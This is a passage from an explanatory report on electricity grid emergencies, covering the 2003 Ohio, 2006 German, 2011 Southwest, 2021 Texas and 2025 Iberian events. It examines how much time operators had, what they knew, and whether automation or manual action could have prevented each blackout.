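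A rule also deserves a much more careful review than any single recommendation can get. At 40 recommendations an hour and two minutes each, reviewing a week of recommendations individually takes 224 hours. A team could spend that time testing one rule against thousands of simulated cases, including cases in which a meter is wrong or a line is already out of service. But a mistake in a rule affects every case to which the rule applies. A badly chosen threshold can cause the same wrong action at twenty substations within the same second. Advance approval therefore needs a limit on the rule's total effect, an expiry date or a condition that forces a new review, and a way to suspend the rule.

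PJM lets operators suspend such a rule for dynamic line ratings, which change with the measured weather. Normally the software checks each new set of ratings and uses it if it passes. An operator who distrusts the ratings can switch to a manual mode, in which a person must approve every new set. The operator can then judge each set individually, but the sets queue for approval again. If 20 lines each sent a new set every ten minutes, again an illustrative figure, the operator would have 120 approvals an hour.

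## Emergencies that left operators minutes or hours

Time to act helps only if operators know they need to act and can do something effective. Official investigations found that people could have prevented the cascades in Ohio in 2003, Germany in 2006 and the US Southwest in 2011 before they began, but did not. In Texas in 2021, operators kept the grid from collapsing by cutting power to millions of people.

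### An alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in eight US states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days. It started in northern Ohio, on the network of the grid company FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that at 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. The uncontrollable cascade began at 16:06, so operators had about an hour to intervene.

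FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. It stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. From then on the operators' screens showed no new alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong. An energy management system can warn operators that its alarms have failed, but FirstEnergy's lacked that function.

When the server that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41, a backup server automatically took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one at 15:08. Their checks showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They had not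 told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again.

Apart from the alarms, FirstEnergy's system kept collecting correct readings for most of the afternoon and passing them to neighbouring companies. Its operators could have found the tripped lines by checking their displays one by one, but they did not know the alarms had failed, so they did not know they needed to.

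The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, could have warned them, but its own analysis was out of action. At 12:15 its state estimator produced a poor fit because the model still included a line that was out of service. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the model, had good results by 13:07, and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. (Troubleshooting also removed a safeguard in Florida in 2008, when an engineer disabled relay protection.)

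MISO's staff noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped in southern Ohio, outside MISO's area, and the estimator failed again because the model did not reflect the trip. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service. Twenty minutes later the operator called PJM, which monitored the line, and learned that it was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and it was running automatically by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

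### Telephone calls that contradicted the screen

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the 345,000-volt lines supplying Cleveland and Akron touched overgrown trees and tripped. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so the line-heating calculation would have predicted no trips. An operator relying on those ratings would have recognized the danger only from a report of the trips.

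Such reports came by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of one of these lines, called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, and the operator replied that there were no alarms and so no problem to see. From 15:35, power plants and another of FirstEnergy's control centres reported voltage spikes and disturbances. The operators began to suspect a serious fault, but they thought it was on someone else's network.

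This was automation bias, but the operators shouldn't be judged too harshly, because a single call is fairly weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the alarms fail on one afternoon in 1,000. The chance that someone calls to report something the screen does not show is 90% if the alarms have failed, and the chance that someone calls with a mistaken report is 2% if they are working. After one such call, the chance that the alarms have failed is about 4%. It rises to 67% after a second, independent call and 99% after a third.

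FirstEnergy's operators should have started from a higher probability of alarm failure. An employee with experience as an operator told investigators that alarm failures were not unusual there. If alarms fail on one afternoon in 100, a single call raises the chance that they have failed to 31%. The operator could check with little effort by looking up the breaker that the caller had named. Even a 4% chance of working without alarms would justify that check.

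Operators can put independent reports together only if one person hears all of them. The Task Force considered the operators' failure to share information the most critical reason they took so long to understand their situation. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines. They kept separate handwritten logs, had no systematic briefing at shift changes, and had no wall map showing everyone which lines were out. A tree-trimming crew added to the confusion when they saw a line short-circuit but named a different one, which the operator could see was still carrying power.

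At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. A few minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. The problem started with a lack of information, and poor checking and communication made it last almost an hour and a half.

### How much load, and by when

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers and, under NERC's policies, the responsibility to do so if the grid required it, but they never tried. The Task Force modeled what would have happened if they had.

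Cutting 500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have lowered the third line's loading from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and cutting 1,000 MW would have lowered it to 81%. Either cut might still not have saved that line, because a tree had already grown into its path. But according to the modelling, shedding load then would have prevented the later trip of the Sammis-Star line, which set off the wider cascade. By 16:05:57, when Sammis-Star was about to trip, operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the area's load, to bring the line's loading down from 120% of its rating to 101%.

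The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of load before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the blackout. In the same report, it warned that by 15:46 "it may already have been too late" for a large cut to matter. The first conclusion assumes the load is already gone, but operators would have needed time to remove it. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customer circuits by remote control. It had designed its plan for energy shortages, in which staff travel to substations and switch groups of customers off and on in turn. Meanwhile, other lines were failing, which increased the amount operators would have had to cut.

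NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to reduce load in the area by 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an order. With that capability, an order at 15:46 would have taken effect by 15:56, ten minutes before the critical trip. In 2003, before this requirement, carrying out the order could easily have taken all of the remaining time, even if the operators had understood the problem perfectly.

AEP and PJM had a better view of the overload, but their remedy was too slow. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare a 350 MW reduction in scheduled power transfers across the region. Such a reduction usually takes effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, but the overloaded line tripped and stayed out of service about six minutes after the request. According to the Task Force, the reduction would hardly have relieved the line anyway, because most of the power on it was serving local customers. Only a large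 cut in power to customers around Cleveland would have worked, and FirstEnergy served those customers.

The companies also used different emergency limits for the Sammis-Star line. PJM called at 15:56 to warn that the line was above its limit, which PJM put at 1,076 megavolt-amperes, but FirstEnergy's limit was 1,310. A flow at PJM's limit would have been at 82% of FirstEnergy's, so both control rooms could have read the flow correctly and still disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

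The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, because they might otherwise hesitate. That seems sensible, since an operator who cuts off a city can rarely prove afterwards that it was necessary. But there is little reason to think that fear of blame decided the outcome in Ohio, because for most of the afternoon the operators did not know they had a decision to make.

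### Eleven minutes in the Southwest

On 8 September 2011, a 500,000-volt line that brought power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. Eleven minutes later, all of San Diego had lost power, along with parts of Arizona, other areas of Southern California and Baja California in Mexico. FERC and NERC (2012) counted about 2.7 million customers without power. A customer is usually one meter, so the number of people was higher. Most of the customers were served by San Diego Gas & Electric, which lost 4,293 MW, and Mexico's state-owned company, which lost 2,150 MW.

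The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade. This time it was a hot afternoon, and plants in San Diego and Baja California were producing about 1,600 MW less than at the summer peak, so that power had to come from elsewhere. When the line tripped, the flow moved to weaker lines and transformers further north and overloaded them.

The grid had been violating the N-1 rule before the line tripped. It then broke down in eleven minutes, although operators were allowed thirty minutes for recovery. The reliability coordinator issued no directives in those eleven minutes, and the grid companies took only limited action.

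Relay settings made the available time even shorter. The Imperial Irrigation District, a grid company between Arizona and San Diego, had transformers with an emergency rating of 110% of their normal rating and had set their relays to disconnect them at 127%. FERC and NERC found that this margin was too narrow for operators to relieve an overload before the relays acted. The transformers might have survived the overload for longer.

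The companies could not quickly restore the original line either. When a line trips, the alternating voltages at its two ends can be so far out of step that reconnecting them could damage generators or destabilise the grid. The companies had no effective tools or instructions for dealing with this, and they restored the line after two hours.

The best opportunity to prevent the blackout therefore came before the first trip. The Irrigation District's own contingency analysis had shown that losing one of its transformers could overload another until it tripped, but its operators were not watching the results. Other companies lacked this information because their models left out parts of their neighbours' networks. They also tended to ignore equipment below 100,000 volts, although the overloaded transformers fed a 92,000-volt network that ran parallel to the main lines. FERC and NERC concluded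 that companies might have avoided the cascade if they had known about conditions outside their own areas and had run or reviewed studies of them in advance. Extra power from plants near San Diego, for example, would have reduced the flow that shifted onto the weaker network.

### A remedy that nobody had calculated

On the evening of 4 November 2006, operators in Germany noticed an overload and acted, but their response made it worse. The grid company E.ON Netz had switched off a high-voltage line across the river Ems at about 21:38 so that a new cruise ship could pass safely underneath. The company had brought the switching forward by several hours. Its operators judged from experience that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule and did not run the calculation that would have tested this.

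About half an hour later, the flow on another line, between the networks of E.ON and its neighbour RWE, rose close to the limit. The companies used different limits for their ends of the line, and E.ON's operators did not account for RWE's lower one. After a call from RWE, they joined two sections of busbar, the metal conductors that connect lines inside a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but the current rose by about 67 amperes, a few per cent of the line's limit, and the line tripped within seconds.

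A simplified example shows how such a mistake can happen. Suppose 1,000 MW flows from one region to another along two paths, one of which contains the overloaded line. Each path has a resistance to alternating current of four units, so each carries 500 MW. An operator joins two busbars to give the power more ways through the substation. If this lowers the resistance of the path with the overloaded line to three units, that path now carries 571 MW. On a real network with hundreds of paths, it is hard to guess whether such a change will raise or lower the flow on a line, let alone by how much. A simulation would have shown the operators the result before they acted.

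ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators, reports that many other lines then tripped, splitting the continental grid into three areas. The western area had too little generation, so its frequency fell to about 49 Hz and relays automatically disconnected roughly 17,000 MW of load. More than 15 million households lost power, according to Modern Power Systems' summary of the interim report by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid companies. Operators rejoined the three areas in less than 40 minutes.

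E.ON blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical failure, as Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006) reported. This explanation is accurate but too narrow, because the operators worked under arrangements that allowed a planned outage to be moved without a new calculation and two companies to use different limits for the same line. UCTE's *Final Report* has separate sections on dispatcher training and on communication between grid companies, both of which are the responsibility of the companies' management.

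RWE's last call came about two minutes before the second switching action, which was probably too little time for a thorough study. But half an hour had passed since E.ON switched off the line over the river, and the company had known about the ship for much longer. Operators could have used that time to prepare and test a remedy.

### Cutting off customers in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants across Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid company for most of the state, had run out of reserves. At about 1:20 its operators ordered local companies to cut 1,000 MW of load. Plants continued to fail, and the frequency fell to 59.302 Hz at about 1:55. By 2:00 the operators had ordered cuts totalling 10,500 MW, and the frequency recovered.

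Generators in Texas could disconnect to protect their turbines if the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes, so operators had less than five minutes to spare. If many plants had disconnected at once, the frequency would have fallen much further, and more plants would have disconnected.

Automatic load shedding would not have dealt with this problem reliably. The frequency stopped falling 0.002 Hz above 59.3 Hz, the level at which the first relays in Texas act. If it had stayed at 59.35 Hz, the relays would not have acted before the generators' nine minutes ran out. The operators could respond to how long the frequency had been low, and to reports of failing plants, which showed that it would keep falling.

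If the frequency had dropped slightly further, the relays would have disconnected the first block of demand within a fraction of a second, which might have stopped the fall. But that block was only about 5% of demand. Assuming demand of 65,000 MW, that is 3,250 MW, less than a third of the cuts operators had ordered by two o'clock. All the blocks together covered about 25%, or some 16,000 MW. If the frequency had fallen to 58.5 Hz, the relays would have disconnected the last block and had nothing left to disconnect when the next large plant failed. The manual cuts dealt with a shortage that grew over many minutes and lasted for days, and they kept the automatic blocks available for a sudden loss of generation.

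*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and NERC, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation, nearly half of the year's peak winter demand, was out of service for more than two days. Operators across all the affected regions cut 23,418 MW of load, including 20,000 MW in Texas. It was the most load operators had ever shed in the United States. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* cites the federal finding that the outages reached over 4.5 million Texans and lasted up to four days for some of them.

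ERCOT had meant to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood lost power only briefly, but too much load had to be cut for that to work. Suppose, using partly illustrative figures, that customers would have used 75,000 MW, companies had reserved 25% of this for automatic shedding, and another 30% was on circuits with hospitals and other critical users. That leaves 33,750 MW to rotate. To keep 20,000 MW disconnected, companies would have had to leave each remaining circuit without power for almost 60% of the time. In practice, many circuits stayed off throughout, while others never lost power. Companies also cut power to some gas wells and processing plants that their lists did not identify as critical, which reduced the fuel available to power plants.

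The Texas Department of State Health Services later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold. The count includes road accidents and does not separate out deaths in homes that lost heating because of the ordered cuts. Some of those homes would have lost power even without the orders. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (FERC and NERC, 2021) states that grid companies ordered the cuts "to avoid entire system blackouts". After a complete collapse, ERCOT would have had to restart frozen power plants with almost no outside help, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. The operators could not prevent severe harm because the plants had already failed, but they very probably prevented a worse disaster.

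Some generators tripped because of the low frequency. According to T&D World's *ERCOT files preliminary report with Texas regulators on February extreme weather event*, 51,173 MW was unavailable on the morning of 16 February, about 2% of it for reasons related to frequency and 54% because of the weather. Faster or larger cuts might have saved a little more generation, but they would not have ended the shortage.

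### What made the difference

Operators in Texas could stop the collapse partly because they understood the problem, had the authority to cut off customers, and had prepared an action they could carry out quickly.

| Emergency | What operators knew | Authority to act | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | FirstEnergy did not know its alarms or lines had failed | FirstEnergy could shed load; AEP and PJM lacked a practical way to relieve its overload | A slow plan for energy shortages |
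| Germany, 2006 | The flow, but not the effect of their switching | E.ON could switch its own equipment | None that operators had tested |
| US Southwest, 2011 | Too little about conditions outside their own areas | Companies could act within their own areas; the coordinator issued no directives | None that worked within eleven minutes |
| Texas, 2021 | The frequency and the growing shortage | ERCOT could order cuts throughout its area | Each local company had an assigned share of the cuts |

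Operators diagnose a problem faster when they have a correct picture of the grid, coordinate faster when authority is clear, and decide and act faster when an action has been prepared. Lacking just one of these can use up all the available time. AEP knew about an overload in Ohio but could not cut the load that caused it. In Germany, E.ON's operators had the authority to switch and did so within minutes, but their speed did not help because they had not calculated the effect of switching.

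ERCOT's operators also had some practice with rotating outages, because the company had ordered 4,000 MW of cuts during a cold spell in February 2011. FirstEnergy's operators lacked practice in emergencies, the problem Bainbridge predicted. They had never experienced a major disturbance, had no simulator training, and learned mainly on the job. All of them held NERC's certificate, but it dealt with basic operation and offered little on emergencies.

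Texas was better prepared, but the comparison is still unfair to the operators in Ohio, because the Texas emergency was easier to diagnose and took less information to handle. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, so one meter reveals a general shortage, and cutting load almost anywhere helps correct it. A line overload depends on which equipment is in service, and cutting load in the wrong place may do nothing or even increase the flow on the line. FirstEnergy's operators would have needed a correct map of the network, an estimate of how each cut would affect the Sammis-Star line, and remote control over the right circuits.

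### What blackout reports leave out

Investigators know how the day ended, so the important clues look more obvious to them than they did to the operators. In a report on the 14 August 2003 blackout, calls about tripped lines appear one after another. The operators heard them between requests about voltage, routine schedule changes and customer complaints, and did not know which calls would matter. It is still fair to criticise them for not checking a breaker that a neighbouring utility had named twice, but less fair to expect them to have seen the whole sequence, which took investigators months to piece together.

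It is unclear when FirstEnergy's operators learned that their alarms had failed. One operator's log has an entry about the failure at 14:14, while the first entry about it in a colleague's log is from 15:45. The Task Force warned that the operators may have written these entries later than the times they gave. If the first entry was written at 14:14, one operator had noticed the failure and did not tell the others. The remedy would then depend more on communication in the control room than on a better alarm for the alarm system. Some data on the cascade that might have helped settle such questions is missing because companies did not record it at the time.

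The claims about what operators could have prevented also depend on models. Engineers can check a model against measurements from before the blackout, as the Task Force did for the Cleveland area, but they cannot observe what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut 1,500 MW that afternoon. Nor can they observe the total collapse that ERCOT's operators are said to have avoided. Some of the verdicts also come from interested parties. UCTE's interim report praised the "immediate and effective response" of the grid companies, which were UCTE's members.

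Selection bias is probably a larger problem than hindsight bias. Suppose operators face 1,000 serious emergencies and handle 990 well. The other ten end in blackouts, and investigators find operator mistakes in nine. Someone who read only those ten reports would conclude that operators fail 90% of the time, when the true figure in this example is about 1%. No comparable collection of reports exists for emergencies that operators handle well. The 2021 Texas emergency is a rare well-documented success, and it received that attention because it was also a catastrophe for millions of people.

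When prevention works, there is even less to investigate. According to NERC (2025), North American operators did not have to shed load during the two significant winter storms of 2024, partly because companies had improved their generators' performance in extreme cold. That result is stronger evidence of good preparation at power plants than of good decisions in control rooms, although operators may have contributed in ways that no public report describes.

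Records of control-room software failures correct some of this bias, because companies report them whether or not a blackout follows. NERC analysed 521 events involving energy management systems that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, almost eight a month. No cascade on the scale of 2003 or 2011 occurred on the North American grid in that period. Losing some of this software is therefore fairly common and usually does not lead to disaster. In Ohio, the software failure coincided with overgrown trees, a power plant that was out of service and a coordinator whose own tools were not working.

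The record is too short to show that such losses are safe. If 521 independent events produce no cascade, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence, at about 3/521, or 0.6% per event. At the reported rate of about 93 events a year, a risk at that limit would mean about one cascade every two years on average. The true risk may be far lower. The count alone also does not show whether operators coped well or were lucky that no important line tripped while they could not see it.

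Voluntary reports are most likely to miss failures like the one at FirstEnergy, because a company can report a failure only after someone notices it. If alarm software stalls on a quiet night and a routine restart clears the fault before anyone expects an alarm, no one reports the failure, and the operators continue to trust the screen.

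## Disturbances that outran the operators

On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than 90 seconds after their voltage began its final rise, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by overvoltage. Experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led the panel, whose 49 members came from grid companies and regulators.

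Operators could do almost nothing in those 90 seconds. But they had been switching equipment all morning, and some of their actions raised the voltage. Whether they had enough time therefore depends on whether one counts the morning or only the last 90 seconds.

### Why a lightly loaded grid has high voltage

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The electric field around its wires produces it, in proportion to the square of the voltage. The magnetic field around them absorbs it, in proportion to the square of the current. When a line carries little power, production exceeds absorption, and the surplus pushes the voltage up. The net amount the line produces is roughly

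Q = BV² − XP²/V²

where V is the voltage, P the power the line carries, B a measure of how much charge its wires store, and X its resistance to alternating current.

For example, a 400-kilovolt (kV) line 100 km long might produce 58 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If it carries 600 MW, it also absorbs about 68 Mvar, so it takes a net 10 Mvar from the grid. If operators reconnect an identical line beside it, each line carries 300 MW and absorbs only 17 Mvar, and together they supply a surplus of about 81 Mvar. Reconnecting the line therefore adds about 91 Mvar to the grid without changing how much power customers use.

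A shunt reactor, a large coil connected between the grid and the ground, removes such a surplus. Its magnetic field absorbs reactive power, often 100 to 150 Mvar at this voltage. A shunt capacitor supplies reactive power and raises the voltage. Both devices are either on or off, so they suit slow changes, such as the fall in demand at night. Generators with automatic voltage control can adjust their reactive power continuously and within seconds.

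Few machines could control voltage quickly in the parts of Spain that needed it. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), conventional generators were the only fast source of voltage control in the centre and south of the country. Fewer large generators assigned to this task were running that morning than on any other day recorded in 2025. EPRI, an American research institute, wrote the review before the panel's final report. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and they have an interest in how blame is divided between power plants and the grid company.

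Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and ordinary power, so they did not respond to voltage. At a typical ratio, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 Mvar of reactive power. If the plant shuts down because the price of electricity turns negative, the grid loses that absorption just as its lines become less loaded, and both effects raise the voltage.

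### Damping the oscillations

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, describes two episodes of oscillation that operators had to deal with in the half hour before the blackout. In an oscillation, power surges back and forth across the grid. From 12:03 to 12:08 it swung about once every 1.6 seconds, which the panel traced to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 it swung once every five seconds, a familiar pattern in which generators at opposite ends of the continental grid speed up and slow down against each other.

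Large oscillations can damage equipment or split a grid, so the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on measures to stop them. Operators reduced exports from Spain to France and reconnected lines inside Spain. They could also set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power, which Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, reports had been highly effective over the years.

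The panel judged the measures effective, but they also raised the voltage. Lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded, and each reconnected line added reactive power, as in the example above. Operators also cut exports by reducing the output of renewable plants, which then absorbed less reactive power. The voltage stayed within the permitted range, so nothing in the rules indicated that the operators had gone too far.

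EPRI is less sure that the measures worked. It used measurements from Iberdrola to estimate the damping ratio, which describes how quickly an oscillation dies away. Grid companies commonly aim for at least 5%. An oscillation with a five-second cycle shrinks by half in about 11 seconds at 5%, but takes 55 seconds at 1%. EPRI found ratios at or below 1% during four episodes that morning and concluded that operators had treated the symptoms. Both the panel and EPRI could be right if each episode ended but the grid remained prone to the next one.

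During the oscillations, voltage fell as well as rose. Operators disconnected shunt reactors to stop it from falling too far, but needed them again a few minutes later.

EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, even a contingency analysis run every five minutes would have been about a dozen actions out of date by its next run. Investigators have not published what Red Eléctrica's own tools showed.

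### The last 84 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV. Then voltages began to rise again. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, smaller ones by another 208 MW, and some rooftop solar systems disconnected because the voltage was too high.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
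| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses |

Each group of plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each trip raised the voltage for the rest. The three large trips, all in Spain, removed 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds.

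The loss of generation then pulled Spain and Portugal out of step with France. The power flowing between two regions on an alternating-current line is proportional to the sine of the angle by which one region's voltage lags behind the other's, so it grows until the angle reaches 90 degrees and then shrinks. As Spain lost plants, it drew more power from France and the angle widened. Once the angle passed 90 degrees, the lines could no longer keep the two grids synchronized, and relays disconnected them. The direct-current link kept carrying power out of Spain at its fixed setting for another three seconds.

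More rotating machinery would not have prevented this. In the panel's simulation of the event with much higher inertia, the grids still lost synchronism. Red Eléctrica also says that inertia was above the recommended level.

At 12:32 operators had about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors connected. The panel found that manual switching was too slow for them to connect the rest in time. From 12:32:00, they had 57 seconds before the first large trip and 76 before the second. If they had recognized the voltage rise after 15 seconds and then connected one reactor every 25 seconds, the pace of that busy ten-minute period, they would have connected one before the first trip and two before the second. That assumption is optimistic, because voltages had just returned to normal and operators had little reason to expect an emergency.

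The operators also had trouble seeing some of the dangerous voltages. Many wind and solar plants connect to the 400 kV grid through collector substations that belong to other companies. EPRI thinks the voltage near Granada was most likely still within limits on the 400 kV side of the transformer but too high on the 220 kV side, where the plants were. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) likewise attributes the first disconnections to overvoltage at collector substations that "remained unobservable". Grid companies had almost no view of rooftop solar either.

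*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a post on a Spanish legal blog, reproduces the panel's finding that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents, which sets the threshold at 30 seconds.

### Two hours of warning

People had some chance to act before the collapse. The panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours earlier. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, date the instability to about 9:00 and found that it grew through the morning. It had also been present on earlier days. On the evening of 22 April, voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 435 kV, and relays disconnected some large customers or plants.

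Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits in recent years without a blackout. An operator who had seen this many times would reasonably expect no blackout the next time, and could easily discount a warning. EPRI raises the possibility that operators had become less sensitive to violations as a result. The evidence is thin, since nobody has published interviews with them. If they had, that would be a failure of attention, which is a different problem from the lack of time at 12:32.

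The voltage limits also gave operators little warning. Other European grid companies keep their 400 kV networks below 420 kV, while Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the relays too low. An alarm at the Spanish limit could therefore have appeared just as the first generators disconnected.

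EPRI reports that voltage at some points rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At 15 kV in 30 seconds, an alarm set at 435 kV would sound 10 seconds before a plant trips at 440 kV, and would give no warning of a trip at 435 kV. An alarm set at 420 kV would sound 30 to 40 seconds before these trips, which is enough time for an automatic switch to act but hardly enough for an operator.

EPRI criticizes the control room for not operating more cautiously after 10:30, when high voltage had already disconnected some customers. Operators could have started more hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly and control voltage automatically. They had relied on a conventional plant in the south-west, but it became unavailable the night before and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. In recorded calls with Endesa's distribution company, operators said that the south was short of plants that control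 voltage and that the market's order of preference, which favors cheaper plants, was an obstacle to starting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators believed they were allowed to depart from that order.

These criticisms come from a review that power companies funded and that used recordings and measurements they chose to provide. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in the matter. It denied any wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel was more critical of power plants than EPRI was, because several large conventional generators had provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

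The UK Energy Research Centre argues in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) that conditions on the day of the blackout were difficult but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". It also notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve a rule change, a kind of delay that operators cannot correct during a shift.

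The panel's simulations support this longer view, showing that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators and planners could have arranged some of those reserves that morning or the day before. It is less certain that the operators on shift should have known how much they needed, particularly at 12:30, when the voltage looked better than it had for much of the morning. By 12:32 it was too late for any action that required their decision.

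### Load shedding in Spain and in Great Britain

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but did not stop the grid from collapsing. Its relays measure frequency, which fell only after the voltage cascade was well under way. They disconnected pumps at hydroelectric storage plants first, then ordinary customers. This helped balance demand with the remaining generation, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raises voltage. EPRI suspects that load shedding made the overvoltage worse. It can also disconnect solar panels on the same circuits as the customers, removing some of the generation it is meant to protect.

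In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, by contrast, the problem was a shortage of generation. Lightning struck a transmission line, and soon afterwards an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired plant and many small generators stopped supplying power. Reserves briefly halted the fall in frequency, but then another unit at the gas plant tripped. The frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz, the threshold for the first stage of load shedding, and relays immediately disconnected customers. The disconnection came little more than a minute after the lightning strike and seconds after the last unit tripped.

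After those relays stopped the fall in frequency, operators in the national control room called on more generation and had the frequency back at 50 Hz within about five minutes of the strike. Local grid companies then reconnected their customers. According to UKERC, over one million had been without power for nearly an hour. Recovery took longer on the railways, where some trains had shut down at the low frequency and could not restart until a technician reached them.

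As with the shortage in Texas, the problem could be identified from frequency alone, so a simple rule was enough. No equally simple rule exists for overvoltage. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage, and so does disconnecting generators that absorb reactive power. The right response is to absorb more reactive power near where there is too much of it.

### Data centres that disconnect together

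Large customers can also disconnect themselves. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic reclosing put the line back into service several times, but the fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. There were six faults in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres have equipment that switches their computers to batteries and backup generators when the supply is poor. Some of this equipment counts the voltage dips and stays on backup if several occur in a short time. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

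The disturbance came from the two kinds of automation acting together. Neither had malfunctioned, and data centres are right to protect their computers, but nobody in a control room could have interrupted the sequence once the faults began. Frequency and voltage rose because demand had fallen, though not dangerously. Operators disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage, and data centre staff had to reconnect their load by hand.

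The grid coped easily with a loss of this size, but data centres are growing. If a larger group disconnected at once, it could cause the kind of overvoltage that tripped plants in Spain. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) describes the regulator's response. NERC formed a task force in October 2024 and issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions, in September 2025. Replies to the alert showed that grid companies lacked specific procedures for large loads and did not coordinate protection settings with the companies that connect those loads.

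NERC followed with a Level 3 alert in May 2026, its highest level, which lists actions it considers essential and requires recipients to respond. NERC calls for protection settings that keep large loads connected during faults that relays clear normally. It also calls for better models, recorders that capture how data centres behave during a disturbance, and tests that check whether a finished facility matches its model. NERC says operators should be able to communicate directly with these customers and give them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

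NERC also prepared a guideline of recommended practices, which is less forceful than the alert. The draft drew more than 850 comments, and the guideline was due for publication on 30 April 2026, subject to a committee's approval. Binding standards will take longer, with the first due to go to NERC's board in December 2026.

An operator can phone a data centre and ask it to reduce its demand before a difficult evening or to reconnect gradually after disconnecting. But a call cannot prevent a disconnection that takes less than a second, so engineers have to prevent it when they choose the settings.

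### What the panel wants automated

For Spain, the panel recommends that grid companies stop relying on manual activation of shunt reactors and control them automatically. According to EPRI, the French grid company RTE already automatically switches about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, far longer than relays normally allow, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid survived.

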